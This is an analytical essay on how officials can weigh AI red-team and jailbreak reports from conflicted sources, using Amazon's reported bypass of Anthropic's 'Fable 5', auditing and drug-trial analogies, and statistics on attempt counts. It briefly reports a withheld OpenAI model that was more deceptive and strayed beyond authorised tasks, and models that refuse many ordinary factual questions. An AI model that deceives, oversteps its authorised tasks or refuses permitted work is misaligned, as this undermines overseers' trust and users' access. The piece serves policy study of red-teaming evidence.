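In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion and an operating profit of $17.8 billion, more than 60% of the company's total operating profit. Those figures cover all AWS customers, most of whom could lose from a serious wave of AI-assisted hacking. A host also has a commercial reason to look for flaws in the models it sells, since customers would blame it if a model caused damage.

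Amazon competes with Anthropic too. It makes its own models, called Nova, and has invested in OpenAI. By the end of March it had put $15 billion into OpenAI and promised up to $35 billion more, subject to conditions. By August it had paid the full $50 billion and owned about 5% of the company, according to *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026). Amazon has also agreed to supply both developers with its Trainium chips, up to five gigawatts' worth for Anthropic and about two for OpenAI.

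AWS sells rival AI models side by side in a service called Bedrock. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* that Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner sales, said Bedrock offers over a hundred models and that "there isn't one model to rule them all". A customer who loses access to Claude can therefore switch to another model and stay with Amazon. In December OpenAI (2026) announced that its specialised cyber security models were available on Bedrock, and said its models had grown faster there than any other provider's in less than six months, which implies they arrived in June at the earliest. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence of why Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5.

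Amazon also has a large government business. It said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, and that it already served more than 11,000 government agencies. A supplier of that size wants officials to find it helpful, and would be in serious trouble if it had known about a dangerous flaw and said nothing. In the June statement, as Axios printed it, Amazon's spokesperson called the company "a leading cloud provider" but did not mention that it was also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

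### Two ways to read a report against one's own investment

Amazon's report can be read as a statement against its own interest, which courts have long given extra weight because people seldom invent things that hurt themselves. At the end of March, Amazon's holdings in Anthropic were worth almost five times what it had put into OpenAI. If it had wanted only to protect its investments, it would have sent the finding only to Anthropic.

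Those figures make the argument look stronger than it is, because it depends on what Amazon expected to lose by speaking up. Anthropic would keep making its minimum payments, and some of its customers would move to other models on Bedrock. A pause of a few days would hardly affect the value of a stake that Amazon had held for years. A long ban on Anthropic's best model could have cost Amazon billions, but it is not clear that Jassy expected any ban when he spoke to Bessent.

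Less charitably, the report may have served one of Amazon's other interests, whether in OpenAI, Nova or its standing with the administration. No public source shows this. Jassy also reportedly warned Bessent about every leading developer's models, which fits poorly with this explanation, though the people who described that warning have their own reasons to present Amazon favourably.

Officials could not tell from Amazon's interests whether its finding was right, because those interests conflicted. Officials could have learned more by running the same technique on the OpenAI models in which Amazon also had an interest.

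Replacing Amazon with another large host would not have helped much. Google, which owned 13.4% of Anthropic when the company went public, sells Claude through its cloud and competes with it through Gemini. Microsoft also invests in Anthropic and sells its models. Anthropic tells investors that all three companies are at once its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or limit. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

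### When a competitor brings the accusation

American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying their models, and officials have made considerable use of these accusations. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Within days OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

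Bloomberg reported the same week that Microsoft's security researchers had watched people they linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and its main cloud host, so in this case too an investor and host supplied evidence, but here the evidence protected its investment.

Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on the company. *DeepSeek Unmasked* called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and quoted OpenAI's statement to the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract the model's reasoning. The committee recommended wider export controls on several grounds, including DeepSeek's handling of user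 data and its access to Nvidia chips, but it relied on OpenAI, the alleged victim, for the distillation claim.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Guo and colleagues published their account of R1 in *Nature*. They said they had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers, but conceded that the web pages in their training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 could have picked up some knowledge from them indirectly. That would explain why the two companies' models sometimes sounded alike, but not the traffic that OpenAI and Microsoft said they had seen.

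The accusations became more detailed in 2026. In February OpenAI told the same House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American research and was using intermediaries to disguise its access. Later that month Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

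Anthropic also presented its complaint as a security issue. It wrote that copied models would probably lack the original's safeguards, and that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it had advocated for years. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned federal agencies in a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by entities based mainly in China. Anthropic had used the same phrase in February, but the shared wording alone does not show where the government got its information.

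These developers had better evidence than anyone else because the traffic passed through their own systems. They also stood to gain from restrictions on a cheaper rival, though an accusation can be honest even when the accuser benefits from it. Anthropic's figures are specific enough to check, but doing so would require the logs, and Anthropic decides who sees them. The accused company cannot easily prove that it had no connection to thousands of accounts under other names.

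The accusations also don't show how dangerous R1 is. A government could be confident that DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of service and still know very little about whether R1 helped anyone build a weapon.

### Testing a rival by consent

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that competitors can also test each other openly. In June and July, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. For the tests, they relaxed some of the outer safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

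Each company found faults in the other's products. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI reported that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. It also reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, although this meant that they gave fewer false answers.

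Each company also published results that were favorable to the other. Anthropic judged o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better, and OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. These findings are the most persuasive in the exercise because neither company had a commercial reason to invent them.

Consent improved the evidence. Each company knew that the other would see the findings and could dispute them, and each had its own models tested in return. Neither was asking a government to act. But consent also limited the evidence. The two companies chose the models, and each used tests it had developed with its own systems in mind, so Anthropic warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

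Access also still depended on the rival's goodwill. On 1 August, before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. A developer with this control could withdraw a rival's access when the tests began to find something serious.

Even without an agreement, a competitor also has reason to hold back because its own model may well have the same weakness. Anthropic said that every model it tried could repeat Amazon's demonstration, so a rival that publicly denounced Fable 5 would have risked questions about its own products. This may be why the five other companies that called officials in June have never come forward, though without their names nobody can say which were competitors.

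### Developers and the experts they choose

The developer knows most about a model and usually has the most to lose from bad news about it, so its evidence deserves particular attention when it goes against the company's interests. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

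No outside accuser could have produced this finding so early, because the public never had the model. The decision also had a visible downside, as Amazon's list of new models on Bedrock at the end of October includes the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The case is still weaker evidence about OpenAI's judgement than about the model. OpenAI wrote the tests, set the pass mark and decided how much to tell the public. A company can also benefit from announcing that it has held something back, since customers and regulators may then trust what it does release. Outsiders learned about one model that failed but have no comparable information about models that barely passed.

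Developers can also exaggerate how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were excellent advertising for it. The Decoder noted that some observers blamed the June order on this kind of marketing. When Anthropic then argued that a bypass in Fable 5 was minor, officials could use the company's earlier evidence to dispute the claim.

An expert whom the developer chooses can add knowledge that the developer lacks, but choosing the expert gives the developer some control over the opinion it gets. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Moussouris, who had long publicly defended the kind of work the report described. Nothing suggests that she wrote anything she did not believe. But a developer can get a favourable opinion without paying for one, by looking up what experts already think and choosing one who agrees with it. It could also ask several experts and publicise only the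 most helpful reply. Nothing indicates that Anthropic did this, but only Anthropic could rule it out.

An evaluator paid by developers has reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult, although it also needs outsiders to believe its results. Its contract may also require it to keep the funding secret. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch later said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems under a verbal agreement not to train on them. FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, but a safety evaluator could agree to the same terms.

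### The government's own interests

The government also has interests of its own. It has intelligence about attackers that no company can match, and it does not sell models, but it does buy them. In the Fable case it was also in a dispute with the developer over military uses. A government that depends on a model has reason to play down the model's faults, though a dispute with the developer may make it find the same faults more alarming.

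Officials also have policies to advance. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration before release. A person familiar with the matter called the June order "a de-facto licensing regime". An order would strengthen that policy whether the danger it was based on was grave or trivial.

Officials also had a reason to stay silent about Fable 5. They had not objected to it after the testing before its launch, so the order implied that they had missed something. This makes it harder to dismiss their alarm as a pretext. But an official who wrongly leaves a model online may have to explain a cyber attack, while an unnecessary shutdown mostly hurts the developer and its customers. That gives even a conscientious official a reason to accept weak evidence.

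### What a disclosure would have to list

Anyone who brings a government evidence against a named model could attach a statement of interests. A line saying that Amazon was "an investor in Anthropic" would have been true and nearly useless. A proper statement would have to cover:

- shares, loans and options in the developer and in its rivals, with their value, voting rights and any promise to invest more;
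- hosting, chip and sales contracts with each of them, including which payments would continue if the model went offline;
- the source's own competing products;
- its government contracts, and any dispute or pending decision involving the agency that receives the report;
- who asked for the test and who paid for it, and any agreement that limits what the source may say;
- which other models the source tested, including results that it left out, and when it told the developer.

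The last item is the most useful because officials can act on it. If Amazon had tested the OpenAI models it had a stake in, the results would have helped show whether Fable 5 was unusual. If it had not, officials would have known to test those models next. The government should make a similar statement about its own dealings with the developer so that the developer does not have to guess at them.

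Disclosure often fails to correct for bias, though. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the experimenters told the guessers this, the advisers inflated their advice further. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up worse off than those who didn't know about the conflict. The paper suggests that disclosure may make advisers feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

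Guessing about coins in a jar is very different from judging a jailbreak report, and a company with a reputation to protect may behave better than a volunteer in an experiment. But the guessers knew the direction of their advisers' bias. An official who read a full list of Amazon's interests on the night of 11 June would have found reasons to suspect both exaggeration and understatement, and could not have known how much to correct for either.

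## How far evidence from an interested party can be trusted

An official who knows that a source is biased still has to decide how much of its report to believe. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, and their answers depend mostly on whether anyone can check what the source says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two standard kinds of model, one in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie, and another in which it can say anything without penalty. Most real reports fall between these two cases.

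### Claims that someone can check

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sceptical decision-maker can sometimes learn everything from a single biased source if that source can hide facts but cannot invent them.

Suppose a company wants a rival's model withdrawn and has found a flaw in it. The company's test logs prove whether the flaw is minor, moderate or severe. A company with logs of a severe flaw will hand them over, so an official who gets no logs can conclude that the flaw is not severe. A company with logs of a moderate flaw then has to hand them over too, or the official will assume that the flaw is minor. Only a company with a minor flaw has a reason to hide its logs, so the official can conclude from missing logs that the flaw is minor.

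An official can rely on evidence from an interested party only if the official knows what that party wants and what it could have shown, and is shrewd enough to count anything missing against its case. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. A heating engineer would know what to ask about the costs of the other furnaces, but most buyers would not.

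Rivalry between sources helps an uninformed official when the sources want opposite things, because each will produce the facts that hurt the other's case. But two rival companies that both want a model withdrawn may leave out the same inconvenient fact.

Keeping a red-team report secret undermines most of this. On 12 June Anthropic had the strongest motive to point out what was missing from Amazon's report, but it had only a verbal description to argue against. Officials could have questioned the report on Anthropic's behalf only if they knew what a complete report would contain. They also could not infer much from what Anthropic left unsaid, because a company cannot disclose facts about a test it has not seen.

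Officials also need to know how many tests the source ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a source that announces one experiment and can then run more in private and reveal only the results it likes. If the decision-maker is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the source could run, and the source would gain from picking among them, the source is less persuasive than if it could commit to running only the announced experiment. An honest red team therefore has its own reason to keep a full log of its tests.

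### Claims that nobody can check

A warning given over the telephone is closer to Kartik's other kind of model, in which the source faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased source in that position can still convey some information, but only in broad categories.

Suppose the severity of a flaw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the official wants a response of matching strength. The source wants a response one point stronger, and minds one that is too strong as much as one that is too weak. If the official believed exact figures, a source that saw a 5 would report a 6. The official would learn to subtract one, the source would start reporting a 7, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

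The source can still choose credibly between two words. It says "minor" if the severity is below 3 and "serious" if it is above 3, and the official responds at the midpoint of that range, 1.5 or 6.5. At exactly 3 the source would like a response of 4, which is 2.5 points from both responses, so it gains nothing by switching words. An official who hears "serious" knows only that the severity is between 3 and 10. If the source wants a response 2.5 points or more above the one the official prefers, the official learns nothing from either word.

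More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that the source can convey more when its preferences are closer to the decision-maker's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* explains that the source can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but nothing if they are directly opposed. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist, but repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

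In the model, the official knows the direction and size of the bias, which was not true in Amazon's case. The model also leaves out reputation. An outright lie would do serious harm to a large government supplier like Amazon, so its claims were more credible than the model implies.

A reader who cannot run the tests in a long technical report has to take the source's word for the results, just as with a telephone call. An agency with the prompts and access to the model may be able to check a report that the developer, Congress and the public cannot. If NSA analysts ran Amazon's technique themselves, the administration could check Amazon's claim, but everyone else still had to trust the NSA.

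### Two advocates or one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two opposed advocates can produce more evidence than a neutral investigator who gathers all of it, even though relying on the neutral investigator seems safer.

In their model, evidence may exist on both sides of a question, finding it takes effort that nobody can observe, and the investigator's reward can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a tester finds that a bypass works on one AI model and then has to try it on rival models. If it works there too, the two findings offset each other and the government does nothing, just as if the tester had found nothing. A tester rewarded when the government acts would therefore rather skip the comparison, while one rewarded when it does nothing could skip both tests and still get the reward.

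Using two advocates avoids this problem, because one gains if the government acts and so looks for the bypass, while the other gains if the government holds off and so tests the rival models. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper on the same problem, also considers contracts that pay for the evidence itself, and concludes that people who already favour a side cost less to motivate than impartial ones.

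The work was split in much this way in the Fable case, where Amazon found the bypass and Anthropic tried the same demonstration on other public models. But having two advocates helps only if the decision-maker hears both before deciding and both can obtain the evidence they need. Anthropic could test other models because it is a large AI company with its own laboratory. A small developer accused by its cloud host might not be able to, and no developer can answer a report it is not allowed to read. If secrecy keeps one advocate from responding, the official has only one side's evidence and would probably do better with the neutral investigator.

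The argument against the investigator is also weaker if the government can pay for accuracy directly. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that it cannot, but this becomes possible when someone else repeats some of the tests.

### What a biased report is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a report should change an official's mind. It needs three figures: how likely a serious flaw was before the report, how often the source reports a flaw that exists, and how often it reports one that does not.

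Imagine 2,000 models, of which 5%, or 100, have a serious flaw. A neutral tester reports 90% of the real flaws and wrongly accuses 5% of the 1,900 sound models. That gives 90 true reports and 95 false ones, so 90 of its 185 reports are right, or about 49%. Written as a formula:

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 ÷ 0.0925 ≈ 0.49

If 100 of 2,000 models are flawed, an interested party that reports 90% of the flawed models and wrongly accuses 40% of the sound ones will make 90 correct reports and 760 false ones. Only about 11% of its 850 reports will be right.

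The neutral tester then repeats the test on those 850 models and confirms 81 of the 90 real flaws (90%) and 38 of the 760 false ones (5%). A successful replication therefore raises the chance of a serious flaw to 81 out of 119, about 68%. The other 9 real flaws and 722 false ones fail to replicate, so a failed replication lowers the chance to 9 out of 731, about 1%.

| Evidence so far | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a serious flaw |
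|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Neutral tester reports a flaw | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Interested party reports a flaw | 90 | 760 | 11% |
| Interested party's report, then a successful neutral replication | 81 | 38 | 68% |
| Interested party's report, then a failed neutral replication | 9 | 722 | 1% |

Both sources catch the same share of real flaws, so the gap between 49% and 11% comes entirely from false alarms. The interested party's reports are still useful for deciding which models to test. They cut the neutral tester's work from 2,000 models to 850 and miss only 10 of the 100 flawed ones.

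The 68% figure holds only if the two parties' errors are independent. Suppose half of the 760 false reports rest on a mistake that the neutral tester shares, such as treating ordinary debugging help as an attack. The tester then confirms all 380 of those and 5% of the other 380, or 19. Only 81 of the 480 confirmed reports, about 17%, are correct. A replicator that adopts the accuser's definition of a serious flaw can therefore add very little evidence, even if it repeats the test perfectly.

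Independence matters just as much when several companies complain. At least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable 5. In this example, each independent report from an interested party multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25. Six independent reports would multiply the odds by about 130, raising the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 87%. If the other five companies had only heard about Amazon's finding, the chance would be 11%, the same as with Amazon's report alone.

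The most doubtful figure is the 40%. The closest real measurements of how far interest distorts evidence come from other industries.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed how auditors were hired and paid. The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

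About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually too little to cover proper sampling. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those whose readings matched worst earned 35,000.

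The researchers also re-checked plants under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

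The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better auditors. In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

The experiment did not end false reporting, as a suspicious number of soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They warn that the results may not hold in other sectors, and that the re-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

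### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has studied the effects of interested funding for longer than most fields. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, last updated its review of the subject, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017 (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues). The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (margin of error 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

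The reviewers' usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did at least as well on most of them and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, the main subject of a red-team report, and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

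A comparison of this kind can mislead, because companies may fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in one of the three trials with other funding. Across her data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

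Oostrom traced most of this to unpublished trials. Companies were more likely to publish when their own drug did well, so the published record could be misleading even if each trial in it was sound. The effect shrank after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005. It was larger when she compared only trials sponsored by different companies, which suggests that rivals testing each other's AI models may produce biased evidence too. Lundh had noticed something similar in the 2012 version of the Cochrane review. According to UCSF's *Industry Funding Changes Study Results Research Shows* (2012), he said that when a sponsored study compared two drugs directly, the sponsor's drug usually came out ahead.

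Other researchers doubt that funding alone biases results. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled research covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. But trials that the funder was likely to have influenced exaggerated the benefits by 12% on average. Preliminary figures from a larger project, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues described at a conference on peer review, suggest that commercially funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10%. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) argues that researchers should abandon the idea of "funding bias" and stop treating private research as suspect because of its origin.

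The finding about influence is probably the most useful for an official, because it gives a reason to ask what the interested party controlled as well as what it paid. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, already tells authors to describe the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial.

### What carries over to AI testing

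Officials should worry more about selective reporting in AI than in medicine. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, so a company cannot run hundreds and pick the best. But a red team can run thousands of prompts in an afternoon, and could report only the results that suit it.

Selective reporting distorts evidence about jailbreaks differently from evidence about drugs. A drug that beats its rival in one trial out of ten probably did so by chance, but a jailbreak that works once in ten thousand attempts still exists, and the 9,999 failures mainly show how hard it is to find. Withheld results from other models matter more, because they could show that the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new. Red-teamers cannot preregister a flaw they have not yet found, but they can commit in advance to testing every jailbreak they find against a fixed list of rival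 models.

The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to evaluators that developers hire before a release. A public body could assign the evaluator, pay it from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of its tests. Copying the scheme exactly would be hard. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way of measuring it. AI companies only began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity this summer. Half of Gujarat's re-checks also took place more than ten days after the audit, and an AI developer might change its model in that time.

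The Gujarat evidence is less useful for judging accusers. The auditors there wanted to please the company they were judging, while a company in Amazon's position raises an alarm about another company's product without being hired to. Paying it from a central fund would not change its motives, and one report is too little to base an accuracy bonus on. The government could still re-check every such report and record whether it held up. After a few years, officials would have a real figure for each company to replace the invented 40%.

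## What a red-team report has to show

A government must decide what a report has to show before it can record whether a company's reports are sound. In June the administration and Anthropic both accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about whether this made the model dangerous. Showing that a model is dangerous takes different evidence from showing that some of its safeguards can be bypassed.

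Getting past a model's safeguards is common, so an official who treated any bypass as grounds for withdrawal could withdraw every model on the market. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, bypassed the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none performed as well under attack as in normal use. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved this year that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

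To justify treating Fable 5 differently from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Amazon's report had to show something worse than a bypass. Anthropic had disclosed a bypass of Fable 5 in the model's documentation. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper, the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. In April the same institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours, and the US government put no export controls on that model.

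### Repeating the result and counting the attempts

CNAS recommends that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak and variants of it before judging how serious it is. Variants matter because a filter may block the exact wording in a report but miss a slightly different one.

A report should also give the number of attempts, including the failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November, attempts to get help with chemical weapons worked 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. A report that mentioned only one success against each would make them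 look equally weak.

Attempts cost money, so they also show how much an attacker would have to spend. The research organisation FAR.AI measured this for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by testing four leading models under identical conditions on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but limited that finding to "the scope of our testing".

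That caution is justified, because a clean result proves less than it seems to. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If NSA analysts had tried Amazon's technique 30 times and failed every time, the technique could still work about one time in ten.

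CNAS reports that in January 2026, 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.5 per 100,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who automated a million attempts could still succeed about 15 times.

Even that figure is too optimistic, because testers reuse ideas. If the 198,000 attempts were variations on 200 ideas, n is closer to 200 and the upper limit is 1.5% per idea. The rule also covers only the kinds of attack that testers tried. The UK institute developed a stronger method of attack in February, so January's clean result was out of date within weeks.

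### Running the same task on other models

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Amazon had shown Fable 5 doing, and on 30 June it named the models it had tried.

| Model | Developer | Found the same flaws | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
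| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic gave the first three as examples of "many less capable models" that found the flaws, so "not named" does not mean that a model failed to find them.

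If the comparison is right, Amazon's report showed no capability gain. But the comparison comes only from Anthropic, which published it without the prompts, the outputs or the number of attempts. Anthropic also did not say whether the other models needed the same manual prompting as Fable 5.

The security experts who signed the open letter in June thought GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could all reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their opinion does not count as a second test, because Moussouris appears to have been the only signatory who had read Amazon's paper.

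The task also cannot show which model is the most capable, because every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic's comparison is therefore good evidence about what Amazon extracted from Fable 5, but much weaker evidence about what someone else could extract with the same technique.

A harder test would settle this by checking whether the bypass gets Fable 5 to do tasks that Mythos 5 can do but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account includes no results from such tasks. Amazon's researchers could also have run this test, since they had Mythos to compare with.

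Outside researchers may now find such comparisons easier to make. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a programme Anthropic has since opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can send the same finding to other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes.

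### What the new filter proves

Anthropic reported that its new filter blocks more than 99% of attempts, but that figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report. The company says any answers that still get through are too vague to help an attacker. It did not say how many attempts the figure is based on. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to support a claim of 99% with 95% confidence.

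When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that found the same flaws. If that comparison is right, the filter does little to limit an attacker. It may have been worth building to get Fable 5 back online, but it is weak evidence that the model was dangerous without it.

The extra false alarms affect ordinary programmers, and Anthropic doesn't give a rate for them. Even a small rate can matter a lot here. Suppose 100 of a million daily coding requests are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones stops 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Whoever proposes a fix should therefore measure both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that does this across models by scoring how well each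 one refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Anthropic is also the only public source for CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure as well, but Anthropic's statement does not include this claim.

Anthropic is therefore the only source for the model comparison, the block rate, the rise in false alarms and CAISI's opinion. The rise in false alarms is the easiest to believe, because Anthropic had no reason to invent a fault in its own product. FAR.AI's independent result came out four weeks after Fable 5 returned, but it concerned the safeguards in general and did not establish what Amazon had found in June.

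### What the output lets someone do

Two models can produce similar text and still differ in how much they help the user. The most direct way to measure that help is to give people a task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes such a test in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

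In a test of a jailbreak, the comparison group should have the other AI models that anyone can already use. Suppose 20 people attempt a hacking exercise with a search engine and four succeed. In a second group of 20, who use ordinary public models, 11 succeed, and in a third group of 20, who use the jailbroken model, 12 succeed. The jailbroken model adds 40 percentage points compared with a search engine, but only five compared with other public models. With groups this small, a difference of one person could easily be due to chance. A report that gave only the first comparison would be accurate but very misleading about how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do.

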